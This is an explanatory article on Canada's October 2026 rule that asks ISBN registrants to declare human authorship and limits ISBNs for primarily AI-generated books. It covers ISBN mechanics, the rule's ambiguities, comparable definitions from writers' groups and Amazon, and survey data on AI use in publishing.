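# Canada's limit on ISBNs for books made with AI

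## What an ISBN is and who assigns it in Canada

An International Standard Book Number, or ISBN, is a 13-digit number that identifies one edition of a book in one format. Shops, distributors and libraries use it to order, sell and catalogue books. Canadian publishers get ISBNs free. Those who publish in English get them from Library and Archives Canada (LAC), the federal institution that keeps the national collection of publications. In October 2026, LAC began asking publishers to declare that a human author wrote the book, and it limited the ISBNs available for books made mainly with generative AI.

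The British book trade was starting to use computers and wanted one short number for each publication. F. G. Foster, a professor at the London School of Economics, studied the problem, and the resulting system, the ISBN, went into use in the United Kingdom in 1967, according to Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec's *Guide sur l'utilisation de l'ISBN* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization made it a world standard in 1970. ISBNs had ten digits until the end of 2006. The switch to 13 digits prevented a shortage of numbers as digital editions multiplied, and it also brought the ISBN into line with the barcodes on other retail goods.

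The International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017) explains that the book trade uses ISBNs for most ordering and distribution, for sales at bookshop tills, and for tracking sales figures. Some countries also use them in paying authors when public libraries lend their books. Canadian law doesn't require publishers to have ISBNs, but a publisher without one can't use the national programme that catalogues books before publication. Booksellers and librarians use those catalogue records to choose stock.

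An ISBN identifies a product. The International ISBN Agency gives the example of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, whose hardback, paperback and e-book editions can each have an ISBN, though the novel as a piece of writing cannot. A PDF and an EPUB file of the same text need separate ISBNs if the publisher offers them separately. A translation also needs its own, as does an edition with a new title or significant changes to the text. A new price doesn't require a new ISBN, and a new cover usually doesn't either. Once a publisher has assigned an ISBN to a book, nobody may reuse it for another, even if the publisher assigned it by mistake. Because different versions need their own numbers, one book can use four or five ISBNs, so ISBNs always outnumber books.

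### Reading one number

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the ISBN 978-0-660-68249-5. The hyphens divide the number into five parts.

- 978 is a prefix that GS1, the organisation behind the world's retail barcodes, has set aside for books. There is a second one, 979.
- 0 is the registration group, which can stand for a country, a region or a language. Agencies in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and English-speaking Canada share groups 0 and 1, so Canada has no digit of its own.
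- 660 is the registrant, normally the publisher. Here it is the federal government. Publishers who expect to bring out many titles get short registrant numbers, which leave more digits for the titles.
- 68249 is this edition of this paper. Five digits give the registrant room for 100,000 publications.
- 5 is the check digit, which lets a computer catch typing errors.

To work out the check digit, multiply the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and by 3 and add up the results:

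9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 6 + 18 + 0 + 18 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 27 = 125

The last digit is whatever brings this total to the next multiple of ten. From 125 to 130 is 5. (If the total already ends in zero, the check digit is 0.)

Mistyping a single digit produces a total that no longer divides by ten, because the error changes the sum by a number from 1 to 9, or by three times that number, and none of these is a multiple of ten. Swapping two neighbouring digits usually does the same, except when they differ by five, as the 4 and the 9 in the consultation paper's number do. If someone reverses them and types 978-0-660-68294-5, the first twelve digits give a sum of 115, which also requires a final 5, so the error goes undetected.

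The check digit only guards against copying errors. A reader can't tell from the thirteen digits who wrote the consultation paper or what it is about, and has to look that up. The federal catalogue entry for the Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada paper gives its title, issuing department, language and electronic format, all of which a cataloguer entered separately.

When a publisher registers an ISBN, the International ISBN Agency requires the book's title, language, product form, imprint, publisher, country and date of publication. Contributors' names are optional, although a publisher who changes the author's name on a later edition has to use a new ISBN. The international rules set no requirements for who the author is or how good the book is.

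An ISBN also has nothing to do with who owns the text. The second page of the consultation paper, for example, lists the Crown's copyright notice and the ISBN on separate lines. Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec warns publishers that the number has no legal value and gives no copyright protection. A legislature can still attach consequences to the number, as Quebec's sales tax law does by exempting certain types of book that have an ISBN. But the international rules do not guarantee that a product with an ISBN counts as a book for tax purposes.

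### Who hands the numbers out

The International ISBN Agency in London supervises the system and appoints agencies around the world, which give numbers to publishers. The publishers decide which number goes on which book. In Quebec, a private publisher receives a list of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 numbers, depending on its plans for the next few years, and uses them in order. LAC's service, ISBN Canada, gives each publisher an online account with a logbook for requesting and assigning numbers, according to its *International Standard Book Numbers (ISBN)*. Under this arrangement, an agency does not need to read a book or see a finished copy before the book gets its number.

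Canada divides the assignment of ISBNs mainly by language. Library and Archives Canada's *About ISBNs* (2025) directs those who publish only in French to Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec (BAnQ), Quebec's national library and archives. BAnQ has been an ISBN agency since 1979. It serves French-language publishers across the country. Within Quebec, it also serves the provincial government and publishers in every other language except English.

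A publisher that works in French and other languages must choose a group when it first requests ISBNs. If it chooses the French-language group, all its ISBNs begin with 978-2, even those for books in English. The group digit therefore shows the publisher's language community, which may not match the language of the book.

Federal departments apply for ISBNs through a separate service. Its rules, set out in Government of Canada Publications' *Apply for an International Standard Book Number and catalogue number*, require a different number for each language edition, so the French version of the copyright consultation can't share the English version's ISBN. In Ontario, the Legislative Library assigns numbers to provincial government publications on LAC's behalf.

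LAC and BAnQ charge publishers nothing for ISBNs. The international rules let agencies charge fees only to recover their costs, and many do. Publishers in the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and Spain pay, while Mexico, like Canada, funds its agency with public money. In Australia, Thorpe-Bowker's *ISBNs are the global standard for identifying titles* lists a single number at AU$44. In the United States, the official agency is a company, Bowker. Ash Davies's *Bowker ISBN*, a price guide that his self-publishing firm updated in August 2026, lists one number at US$125 and ten at US$295.

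That is a modest expense for somebody with one novel, but a publisher that brings out 200 titles in a year, each as a paperback and an e-book, needs 400 ISBNs. At the American price for blocks of ten, they would cost US$11,800, although Bowker gives discounts on larger blocks. In Canada they are free, so price doesn't discourage anyone from asking for a great many, and an agency that wants to limit demand has to do it through its terms.

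### Who may have a Canadian ISBN

To qualify, a self-publishing author must be physically in Canada. A publishing company must have its main place of business there, and at least 75% of its employees must physically be in the country. Library and Archives Canada may ask for proof of address, identity or publishing operations at any time. ISBN Canada's *International Standard Book Numbers (ISBN)* carried a notice that a new account could take up to two months.

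The remaining terms require the publisher to have the legal right to publish the works and to hold the intellectual property in them, and the works must be available to the Canadian public on publication. A publisher may not sell its ISBNs, pass them to anyone else, or open several accounts to get around a limit. LAC reserves the right to limit how many ISBNs it gives out and how often, to ask for reasons when a request is large or repeated, and to suspend accounts. The terms granting these powers don't mention AI, and LAC could use any of them against a publisher whose books are made entirely by humans.

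Publishers also agree to legal deposit, the duty to give copies of their publications to the national library. Canadian law has imposed this duty since 1953, according to Arlene Whetter's *Improving your online experience* on LAC's blog. Under the *Library and Archives of Canada Act* (2004), a publisher that makes a publication available in Canada must send two copies within seven days, at its own expense. Each version, edition or form counts as a distinct publication. The copies become Crown property and part of the national collection. A publisher that fails to send them commits an offence and can be fined.

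The Government of Canada's *Legal Deposit of Publications Regulations* (2006) relax the deposit requirement for some publications. Publishers need to send only one copy of an online publication or of a book with a print run under 100. For some classes of material, they must send copies only if LAC asks in writing.

LAC administers both legal deposit and ISBNs, and uses the same 75% threshold for both to decide who is a Canadian publisher, so the two are easy to confuse. But the Act requires publishers to deposit their books whether or not the books have ISBNs. The two also differ in what LAC looks at. For legal deposit, it receives a physical or digital copy, and Library and Archives Canada's *About legal deposit* sets standards for that copy. Books must have been edited and have few typographical errors, and LAC doesn't usually accept material without a specific author or authoring body.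 Neither depositing a book nor giving it an ISBN registers copyright.

### Products that LAC refuses by format

LAC doesn't assign ISBNs to some products, whoever publishes them. Some of these have their own international numbers. Sheet music has the ISMN, and magazines and newspapers have the ISSN. Others, such as mugs, jewellery, board games and tarot cards, are not books.

LAC also refuses ISBNs to some products that resemble books. It excludes colouring books "without significant text", activity books such as crosswords and sudoku, calendars, and what it terms low-content products: diaries, journals, logbooks, notebooks, planners and sketchbooks. It also excludes customizable products. The international rules similarly exclude personalised books, where the customer decides the contents and hardly anyone else can get a copy.

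The reasoning behind this is fairly old. The deposit regulations, in force since January 2007, require publishers to send blank books, calendars without accompanying text and colouring books without text only on request. In both cases, the test is roughly whether the item contains anything to read.

That test leaves some room for argument over how much text in a colouring book is significant, but a person can settle most cases by looking through the product, without knowing how it was made. LAC's rule on AI depends on how the book was written, so it can treat two paperback novels differently even if they have the same length and similar covers and prose.

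## What the October 2026 rule says

The rule is four sentences long. It appears on the web page where Library and Archives Canada (LAC) explains ISBNs to publishers, under the heading "Use of artificial intelligence", right after the list of products that can't have an ISBN. LAC first issued the page in July 2025 and last modified it on 9 October 2026. The page's table of contents leaves out the AI heading, so LAC may well have added that section after the rest.

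### The wording

As Library and Archives Canada (LAC) words the rule, anyone who registers with ISBN Canada thereby declares "that your publication was written by a human author", and nobody has to sign a statement for each book. LAC's *Apply for an ISBN account* explains that a publisher creates an account only once and requests all its ISBNs through it. Registration is therefore an odd time for the declaration, because a company that registers in 2026 may still be requesting ISBNs in 2036 for books that nobody had started writing when it registered.

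Publishers who registered years ago made no such declaration, and it isn't clear whether they must make one now. Library and Archives Canada's *Statement of use*, which publishers accept when they register, covers only the listing of their names and contact details in two public directories. The statement is undated and may be older than the AI rule.

The publisher, who may not be the author, makes the declaration. Self-publishing authors know how they wrote their books, but a company with forty authors has to vouch for how each of them worked without having seen it.

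The next sentence allows AI tools "only for limited support tasks" and gives three examples: brainstorming ideas, checking grammar and formatting the book. Because these are examples, LAC leaves room for similar tasks, such as compiling an index. The word "only" matters more than the examples. If AI drafted one of a novel's thirty chapters, the publisher could truthfully say that a human wrote the novel, but could hardly describe drafting a chapter as limited support.

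ISBN Canada "limits the quantity of ISBNs" for works whose content is primarily AI-generated, and LAC lists text, illustration and translation in brackets after "content". EconoTimes' *Canada Limits ISBN Allocations for Books Made Mainly With AI* (2026) takes this to mean that the limit applies if any one of the three is primarily AI-generated. On that reading, the limit covers a story that a person wrote and an AI illustrated. LAC could also have meant the content as a whole, and then a long novel with a few AI drawings would not be limited.

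LAC doesn't publish a figure for the limit or say what it counts, which could be ISBNs per publisher, per title or per year. A limit of five per publisher might cover five e-books, or one novel in all its formats. Amazon's self-publishing service, by comparison, allows three new titles a day, according to Jane Friedman's *How AI-Generated Books Could Hurt Self-Publishing Authors*. That limit is generous, at more than a thousand titles a year, but a publisher can tell when it has reached it.

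LAC says in the last of the four sentences that it is reviewing its policy on AI content and that its guidance may change. It does not say when the review will end.

LAC gives no reason for the rule in the four sentences. The headline of Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats* (2026) connects the rule with copyright, which LAC's AI section doesn't mention. The connection isn't obvious, since an ISBN has no bearing on copyright.

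Workload is another possible motive. The notice about the two-month wait for new accounts explained that ISBN Canada had recently received a large number of requests that needed extra processing. With a chatbot, a person can produce books, and so request free ISBNs, much faster. But the notice doesn't mention AI, and LAC hasn't published a breakdown of the requests. They may have needed extra processing for another reason, such as missing proof of address.

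### A ban, a limit or a condition

LAC has not banned AI-generated books from the ISBN system. It does ban some other products, such as sudoku books, which are ineligible even if the publisher wants only one ISBN and has never asked for another.

The rule from Library and Archives Canada (LAC) sets a condition and a limit. Everyone who registers must declare a human author before receiving any ISBNs, including writers who have never used AI. LAC also limits how many ISBNs it gives to publishers with primarily AI-generated works.

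News coverage has blurred this distinction. The Global News headline, "Cracking down on AI books", could mean any of the three. The summary below it is too broad, describing a policy to limit books "created using artificial intelligence". A novelist who asks an AI for ideas and has it check her commas has used AI in creating her book, but LAC allows both. The policy also limits ISBNs rather than books. Since ISBNs are optional, even an outright refusal wouldn't stop a book from being published.

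### Declaring a human author for an AI-generated book

The condition seems to conflict with the limit. If ISBN Canada limits how many ISBNs it issues for primarily AI-generated works, it presumably issues some. But it is hard to see how anyone could honestly request them, since everyone who registers declares that a human wrote the publication.

Suppose a man in Halifax prompts an AI to write a detective novel, changes very little, and wants two ISBNs, one for the paperback and one for the e-book. Whether he can get both depends on what Library and Archives Canada (LAC) means by its rule.

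LAC may intend the declaration to settle the matter. If so, the man gets no ISBNs because he can't truthfully make it, and the limit is a fallback for AI-generated books that get into the system anyway. This reading accounts for both the declaration and the word "only" in the sentence on AI tools. But "limits the quantity" is a strange way to write "none", particularly just below a list of things that get no ISBNs.

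LAC may instead see human authorship as the normal case and tolerate a small number of exceptions. It would then give the man his two ISBNs but refuse when he came back with forty more detective novels. This is the natural reading of a limit on quantity. But LAC describes no way to register without making the declaration, or to tell it that a particular book is AI-generated. The man would therefore have to make a false statement to get ISBNs that LAC was willing to give him, unless he wrote to LAC to ask.

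Part of the conflict disappears if the declaration covers only the writing. A woman who wrote a children's story and had an AI draw the pictures can truthfully say that a human author wrote it, and the limit still applies to her because of the pictures. A publisher that issues an AI translation of a Spanish novelist's book is in the same position. This reading makes sense of two of the three kinds of content in LAC's brackets, pictures and translations. The third is text, so the conflict remains for the man in Halifax.

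Someone who uses AI to write an entire novel might argue that he is the author because he had the idea, wrote the prompts and put his name on the cover. That reading would make the declaration easy to sign but nearly meaningless. It also conflicts with the sentence on AI tools, because writing a whole novel is not a limited support task.

Of these, tolerated exceptions seem the most likely for text, because LAC has a list of ineligible products and didn't put AI-generated books on it. EconoTimes similarly concludes that the guidance doesn't make every AI-assisted book ineligible, but that is a weaker claim, since LAC expressly permits some assistance. LAC could settle the question by telling publishers how to report an AI-generated work. The policy is under review, so the four sentences may be a provisional text that nobody has checked for consistency.

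### What LAC can do to a publisher

Most of LAC's powers over publishers come from the general terms for accounts and requests.

| What LAC may do | When |
|---|---|
| Check that a publisher is eligible | At any time |
| Ask for supporting documents | LAC names no trigger |
| Audit a publisher's profile or its use of ISBNs | LAC names no trigger |
| Ask a publisher to justify a request | The request is large or repeated |
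| Limit the number or frequency of ISBNs | LAC names no trigger |
| Reduce or deny a request | The publisher's use of ISBNs suggests misuse |
| Restrict access to its services | LAC has identified misuse |
| Suspend access to ISBN services | LAC names no trigger |
| Refuse or suspend an account | The publisher hasn't followed the terms |
| Limit the ISBNs for a work | AI primarily generated the text, illustrations or translation |

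Only the limit on primarily AI-generated works is tied to AI. EconoTimes points out that LAC doesn't present its general powers as a penalty for using AI or describe a separate process for checking whether a publisher has used it.

The general terms can still apply to AI-generated books. When publishers request ISBNs, they confirm that they will follow "any guidance issued by Library and Archives Canada", and LAC calls its text on AI "our guidance". Read together, these mean that a publisher who ignores the AI rule breaks the request terms, and LAC may suspend accounts for that. This would also apply to publishers who registered before the declaration existed, because they accept the terms with each request. Publishers also promise that the information they provide is accurate, so a false declaration would itself be a breach. LAC hasn't made either connection itself, and it may not intend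 to use its powers this way.

Even without the AI rule, LAC could have asked someone requesting 500 ISBNs for AI-written novels to justify the request, then cut it to five. The AI rule adds a ground that doesn't depend on how many ISBNs a publisher requests, so in principle LAC could apply it to a publisher with a single book. The rule also gives publishers advance notice that how they made the book matters.

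It would be hard for Library and Archives Canada (LAC) to check how a book was made. None of the proofs it names, such as proof of address, would show whether AI wrote any of the text. LAC can also ask for supporting documents, which could include early drafts or an author's notes, but it doesn't say that it will ask for these or what it would accept as proof. The terms don't set a fine for a false declaration, and the most severe penalty LAC mentions is the loss of the account.

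### How the rule came about

In January 2024, more than two years before the rule appeared, the Canadian Authors Association (2024) and ten other book-industry bodies told the federal government that copyright belongs exclusively to human creators. They asked the government not to extend copyright to AI-generated products, and not to let AI companies train models on books without permission.

That May, ten organisations from the industry met parliamentarians and officials in Ottawa. At a reception on Parliament Hill, they displayed some of the thousands of Canadian books that AI companies had used for training without consent. They wanted a market in which these companies pay for licences, and rules requiring them to disclose what they train on. Both sets of demands dealt with copyright and training data, and neither mentioned ISBNs.

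Avis (2026) reports in *Receipts, Please*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI and writing, that the association lobbied for the ISBN rule, but doesn't say when the lobbying began or whom the association approached. The report doesn't prove that the lobbying led to the rule, especially as LAC had a backlog of requests at the time.

On 25 September 2026, The Canadian Press' *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* reported that the country's main book prizes largely leave it to publishers to make sure that humans wrote the honoured books. Two weeks later, Library and Archives Canada (LAC) modified its page on ISBNs.

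Library and Archives Canada (LAC) made the change quietly. Its *Updates*, a running list of its news, has two items for October 2026, one on its scholar awards and one on technical issues, and neither concerns ISBNs. The date of 9 October applies to the whole page, and LAC doesn't mark what it changed that day, so the AI wording could be somewhat older. Global News, which had reported the change by 23 October, described it only as recent.

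The Canadian Authors Association, which had asked for the rule, welcomed it as "only a first step", a phrase EconoTimes took from the Global News report. According to Avis, the association was still waiting to hear how LAC would monitor and verify the declarations, and what would happen to anyone caught lying. As of 25 October, Avis knew of no answer from LAC.

The Association of Canadian Publishers, whose members would be making the declarations, opposes AI replacing human creative work, EconoTimes reports. That position is about AI in general, so a publisher could hold it and still dislike the paperwork. On translation, though, the view of the association's president, Lisa Quinn, is close to LAC's. Avis reports that she sees a radical difference between a translator using AI to help understand a sentence and someone having generative AI translate a complex work. LAC counts the second as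 AI-generated content, but doesn't say whether the first is a support task.

*Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 23 October 2026) describes renewed attention to AI in publishing after Les Éditions du Boréal, a Montreal publisher, cut ties with a debut novelist accused of using it. The novelist denies that AI wrote the book. Boréal had published the novel in French, and publishers that publish only in French get their ISBNs from BAnQ. LAC's declaration is for those who register with ISBN Canada. The best-known Canadian dispute over AI authorship that month may therefore have involved a book that the new rule wouldn't have covered.

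### LAC's own use of AI

Library and Archives Canada (LAC) is itself enthusiastic about AI. Its position statement, *AI is here and LAC is ready*, calls the technology "a transformative opportunity". LAC sees AI as a way to write catalogue descriptions, read old handwriting, suggest related material and improve searches of the collection. It was already planning pilot projects when its newsletter for information managers, *Governance and Recordkeeping, January 2026*, highlighted the statement.

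It is mostly unfair to call LAC hypocritical for letting AI describe its books while restricting books that AI wrote. A catalogue description helps readers find a work, and few readers care who wrote it as long as it is correct. LAC also commits to using AI to support its staff without replacing them, and to having people review decisions that affect access to the collection. It holds publishers to much the same standard by restricting AI to support tasks.

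LAC gives human review more weight in its own work than in the books it considers for ISBNs. It accepts a catalogue description drafted by an AI if a librarian checks and corrects it. Under the ISBN rule, though, a guide to mushrooms drafted by an AI is still primarily AI-generated even if an expert on fungi checks and corrects every page. LAC could defend this difference by saying that a book, unlike a catalogue entry, carries a claim about its author, but it hasn't done so.

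Library and Archives Canada (LAC) acknowledges that its position statement does not cover copyright, the definition of creation, or how AI affects legal deposit and the choice of what to collect. At the time, LAC was still working through those questions with colleagues in government and at other libraries, archives and museums. The ISBN rule settles a small part of the question about creation but does not change legal deposit. LAC could refuse to give the man in Halifax an ISBN for his detective novel and still be entitled to ask him for two copies of the paperback.

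## Where AI assistance ends and AI generation begins

To follow Library and Archives Canada's (LAC) rule, a publisher has to know when a book counts as "primarily" AI-generated, but LAC doesn't define the word. Two writers' organisations and Amazon have made similar distinctions for their own purposes, and all three are more specific than LAC.

### Four definitions

"Primarily" suggests a share of the content, presumably more than half, but LAC doesn't say how to measure that share. A picture book with 600 words by a person and 30 drawings by an AI would be entirely human-made if measured by words, but almost entirely AI-generated if measured by space on the page. The same problem can arise within a text. If a chef writes short recipes for a cookbook and has an AI write a long introduction to each, most of the words are the AI's, though people buy the book for the recipes.

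LAC doesn't say what happens to books that go beyond the AI uses it permits but don't fall under its limit on ISBNs. One example is a novel with one AI-drafted chapter out of thirty. Drafting a chapter is more than a support task, but a person wrote most of the book, so the limit doesn't apply.

The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* defines a human-authored book by where its text came from, rather than by the share that AI generated. In November 2026 the union, which represents professional authors, launched a logo that members can put on qualifying books. The author must have created the text through their own "skill, labour, and judgment", which is close to the test of originality in Canadian copyright law, and can't have produced it by prompting generative AI. A single prompted page would therefore presumably disqualify a book. Authors may still use AI for spelling and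 grammar, research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that doesn't generate text.

The union took the idea from writers' organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American organisation, the Authors Guild, allows slightly more AI text than the union does but much less AI planning. Its *Human Authored FAQ* requires humans to have written all but a "de minimis" (trifling) amount of the text. Like LAC, the Guild bases its limit on a share, but that share is close to zero. An author may accept an AI's corrections to single words but may not have it rewrite full sentences. As a rule of thumb, the Guild considers that a tool has gone too far once it is "adding text or appreciably changing text" rather than just correcting errors.

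The Guild accepts AI outlining only at a very high level. It warns that having an AI develop the plot and characters goes against the spirit of the label, even if none of the AI's words end up in the book. AI may suggest the title or compile the index, since the label covers only the body of the work.

Amazon's distinction for KDP, its self-publishing service, dates from September 2023 and is the oldest of the four. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* placed it in the context of growing concern over AI-generated e-books. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* define content as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted if a person created it and used AI to improve it, or took only ideas from the AI. Authors may publish both kinds and need to tell Amazon only about AI-generated content.

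Amazon's test depends on whether a person or an AI made the first version. LAC classifies whole works, but Amazon applies its test to each piece of content, so an author has to tell Amazon about even one AI-generated drawing in a 400-page novel.

None of the four definitions directly measures how much control a person had over the AI. One submission to the federal copyright consultation, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, argues against rigid rules and proposes considering whether the person used AI with "sufficient creative control". Such a test could distinguish a writer who spends a year steering an AI through 200 revisions from the man in Halifax who prompted a detective novel and changed very little, though all four definitions treat their books alike. But deciding whether the control was sufficient would require studying how each book was made, and LAC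 assigns ISBNs without seeing the book.

### Eight hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to eight books. LAC hasn't ruled on cases like these, so its answers are inferred from the wording of the rule, as are several of the others. For the two writers' organisations, "yes" means the author may use the Human Authored logo.

| How the book came about | LAC | Writers' Union | Authors Guild | Amazon |
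|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes a detailed outline, AI writes the prose | Limited | No | No | Disclose |
| AI writes a detailed outline, a person writes the prose | Probably not limited | Yes | Doubtful | Nothing to disclose |
| AI writes a draft, a person rewrites every line | Unclear | Probably no | Unclear | Disclose |
| A person writes a draft, AI rewrites every line | Unclear | Probably no | No | Nothing to disclose |
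| A person writes the text, AI makes the pictures | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but not on an AI cover | Disclose |
| AI translates, a translator corrects | Probably limited | No | No | Disclose |
| A person talks, AI turns the recordings into prose | Probably limited | No | No | Unclear |
| A ghostwriter writes the book without AI | Not limited | Only for the ghostwriter | Only if the ghostwriter signs | Nothing to disclose |

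Authors can't always get a ruling on unclear cases. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the union can't advise members on whether a particular work qualifies.

The Writers' Union, Amazon, the Guild and LAC all treat a book as AI-generated if an AI wrote the sentences, even if a novelist planned every scene over forty pages. They differ on a book that an AI outlined and a person wrote. The Writers' Union expressly allows AI outlining, and Amazon lets an author take ideas from an AI without reporting it. The Guild would object to an outline that settled the plot. LAC permits brainstorming, and a scene-by-scene plan is more than that. But LAC's limit concerns text, illustrations and translations, and in this case a person wrote the text.

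Amazon's disclosure rule produces its oddest results when a draft is rewritten. Suppose one woman has an AI draft her memoir and then rewrites every line, while another writes her own draft and has an AI rewrite every line. Amazon requires only the first woman to disclose AI-generated content, although her published sentences are her own and the second woman's are the AI's. That looks backwards if the aim is to know who wrote the published words. Amazon might reply that authors remember who wrote the first draft but are poor judges of how thoroughly they reworked it.

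The Guild would not allow its logo on the second memoir. It might allow it on the first, because no AI-written sentence remains, but the AI probably shaped what that memoir covers and in what order. The Writers' Union would probably refuse both, because both women used AI to generate text. Under LAC's limit, both women used AI for more than support tasks, but whether an AI "primarily generated" the text depends on whether LAC considers the draft or the finished version.

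The definitions can conflict over pictures. The Writers' Union's declaration covers only the text, and the union accepts picture books as long as they have some printed text. An author could therefore put the Human Authored logo on a children's book in which an AI drew every picture, even if LAC treated the same book as primarily AI-generated and limited its ISBNs. The Guild's definition also covers only the text, but the Guild doesn't allow its mark on AI-generated cover art. Amazon asks about all AI images, inside the book and on the cover. LAC refers only to "illustration", so it isn't clear whether it considers covers.

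Suppose a retired fisherman dictates forty hours of memories. If software only transcribes them, he has written his book by any of these definitions. If an AI turns the recordings into chapters, the stories and some of the phrases are his, but most of the sentences aren't. Under Amazon's definitions, that book is AI-assisted if the recordings count as content he created, because the AI has then refined his work, and AI-generated if they count only as raw material.

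He could also hire a ghostwriter. The Writers' Union lists help with finding one among its services, but the fisherman couldn't use its logo on the book, because the person making the declaration must be the sole author of the text. (For now the union also excludes co-authored books and anthologies, whether or not anyone used AI.) LAC's declaration requires a human author but doesn't specify who. The fisherman can therefore get ISBNs without the AI limit if a person turns his recordings into a book, but may face the limit if an AI does, even though he contributed the same forty hours.

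That also weakens the Halifax man's claim to be the author of his detective novel. People who hire a ghostwriter can put their names on the cover and may have supplied all the ideas, but they haven't written the book. If he is in their position, no human wrote the novel.

### Translation

Lisa Quinn of the Association of Canadian Publishers says the term AI technology is broad and sees nuance in how people use assistive tools, according to The Canadian Press' *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026). For example, she contrasts AI help with one sentence with AI translation of a complex work.

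Her distinction is persuasive because a translator contributes the wording of a book, along with a good deal of judgment about tone and meaning that the reader sees only through that wording. The plot, characters and facts are already in the original. A translator who asks an AI what a Spanish idiom means still has to find the English for it, but an AI that supplies the English for a whole novel has done most of the translator's job.

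Many real cases will fall between Quinn's two. A translator might run a 300-page Spanish novel through an AI and then correct the English against the original, changing a few words on some pages and whole paragraphs on others. Amazon counts this as an AI-generated translation however much she changes. The two writers' organisations treat a translation as a separate work with its own copyright, so the Spanish text can be human-authored even if the English version isn't. LAC's answer again depends on the word "primarily". If the translator replaced two sentences in three, she could fairly say that most of the translation was hers, but she would need to have kept the AI's version to prove it.

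### Who produced the words

In most of these cases, the answer depends much more on who produced the words or pictures than on who had the ideas. This is reasonable, because writers have always taken ideas from other people. An editor suggests a different ending, a friend supplies an anecdote, a copy editor fixes the commas, and nobody thinks that any of them wrote the book. If a novelist writes every sentence herself, it is hard to see why she should lose her claim to the novel because a chatbot suggested the ending instead of her editor.

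Authors can also apply this line to their own work, because they usually know whether they wrote a paragraph. Few could say what share of their ideas came from somewhere else, whether or not they used AI.

The argument is weakest for books that people read mainly for the ideas. In a whodunit, the puzzle may matter more than the prose, and a reader who learned that a chatbot had devised the murder, the clues and the solution could reasonably feel cheated, even if the author wrote every word. The Guild acknowledges this when it says that plot and characters become part of the text. But if ideas from AI count, somebody has to decide how many are too many, and "a very high level" gives authors little guidance.

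### What the finished book can't show

A more practical objection is that nobody can tell from the finished book where assistance ended and generation began. The sentence "The harbour froze early that year" reads the same whether a novelist thought of it, took it from a chatbot or rewrote the chatbot's version. The Authors Guild knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material. Some of the definitions also depend on who came up with the plot, or whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft, which even a perfect detector of AI wording couldn't establish.

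The evidence therefore has to come from outside the text. When Boréal dropped its debut novelist, Thélyson Orélien, it cited the metadata of some documents but didn't specify which metadata. The Canadian Press reports that Orélien denies using AI to write the novel but has said he used it for research. The Writers' Union allows using AI for research, as long as the AI generates none of the text. By that standard, proof that he used AI while working on the novel wouldn't settle the dispute unless it also showed what he used it for.

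Authors themselves may not be certain. One reader, commenting on an article by Friedman about the Guild's logo, imagined a manuscript years in the making. The author might not know whether her first editor used AI. She might have asked a chatbot to rework a paragraph in the third draft and since deleted the chat. She could hardly say whether the "wee bit" of AI in her book was assistance or generation.

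Friedman considers a certificate meaningless without independent verification. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, answered that consumers already rely on marks such as "gluten free" and "woman-owned". But a laboratory can test bread for gluten, and an inspector can check a company's ownership records. A novelist's claim of authorship can be harder to verify, because the novelist may have kept a full set of drafts or only the final file.

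A rule can still sensibly depend on how something was made, even if the product doesn't show it. The difficult cases also matter less for LAC than for the writers' organisations, because LAC limits ISBNs and doesn't say it refuses them outright. Someone with one AI-illustrated picture book, who needs one ISBN for the hardback and another for the e-book, might never reach the limit. The man with forty detective novels probably would, and his books can be classified without a fine distinction.

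### How the book trade uses AI

If LAC forbade AI altogether, it wouldn't have to define "primarily". The number of people affected by such a rule would depend on how widely the book trade already uses AI.

The best figures come from a survey by the Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade association, and BookNet Canada, which provides data and technology to the Canadian book trade. They ran it for the second time in the summer of 2026, closing it on 10 July. BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) reports 771 responses from professionals in the United States and Canada, compared with 559 responses to the first survey in 2025.

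BookNet Canada's *How are you approaching AI?* (2026) invited employees and freelancers to take an anonymous survey, whether or not they used AI. *AI use across the North American book industry survey 2026* (2026), on The Writers' Union of Canada's website, extended the invitation to almost everyone who handles books, including illustrators, literary agents, wholesalers and library staff. The survey covered AI use by respondents and their organisations, as well as its benefits and the worries it raises.

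| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 559 | 771 |
| Respondents whose organisation uses AI | 48% | 63% |
| Respondents who use AI as individuals | 46% | 38% |

The 2026 figure for individuals is from Sutton (2026) in *Industrie du livre en Amérique du Nord*, which describes it as use without supervision. Some people may have moved from their own chatbot accounts to tools that their employers provide, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people use AI. Sutton also reports that AI use reached 88% in companies with more than 100 employees, and that 72% of active users saw gains in efficiency or productivity. Several respondents mentioned the time it takes to correct the AI's mistakes and train staff.

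People chose whether to answer the survey, so these percentages may overrepresent those with strong feelings about AI, whether for or against. The 63% is a share of respondents, so a large publisher with ten employees in the sample counts ten times. The figures also combine two countries and many trades, so a bookshop that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts as an organisation that uses AI, even if it has never applied for an ISBN.

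What people use AI for matters more to a rule about books. In BookNet Canada's *Results from the AI use across the North American book industry survey* (2026), which covers the 2025 responses, administrative and operational tasks were the most common use, reported by 29% of respondents for their organisations and 24% for themselves. Marketing was also at 29% for organisations, followed by data analysis at 21%. Translation was rare, at 4% according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Industry Is Divided Over AI Adoption, Says BISG Survey*. Most of this use supports the work surrounding a book, and none of the three leading tasks requires AI to write any of the book's text.

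One way to ban all AI would be for LAC to refuse ISBNs to any publisher that used AI for anything. The survey suggests this would shut out a large part of the industry, including most of the big companies, mainly because they use AI for office work and publicity. That would be absurd, and it would do nothing in particular for human authors.

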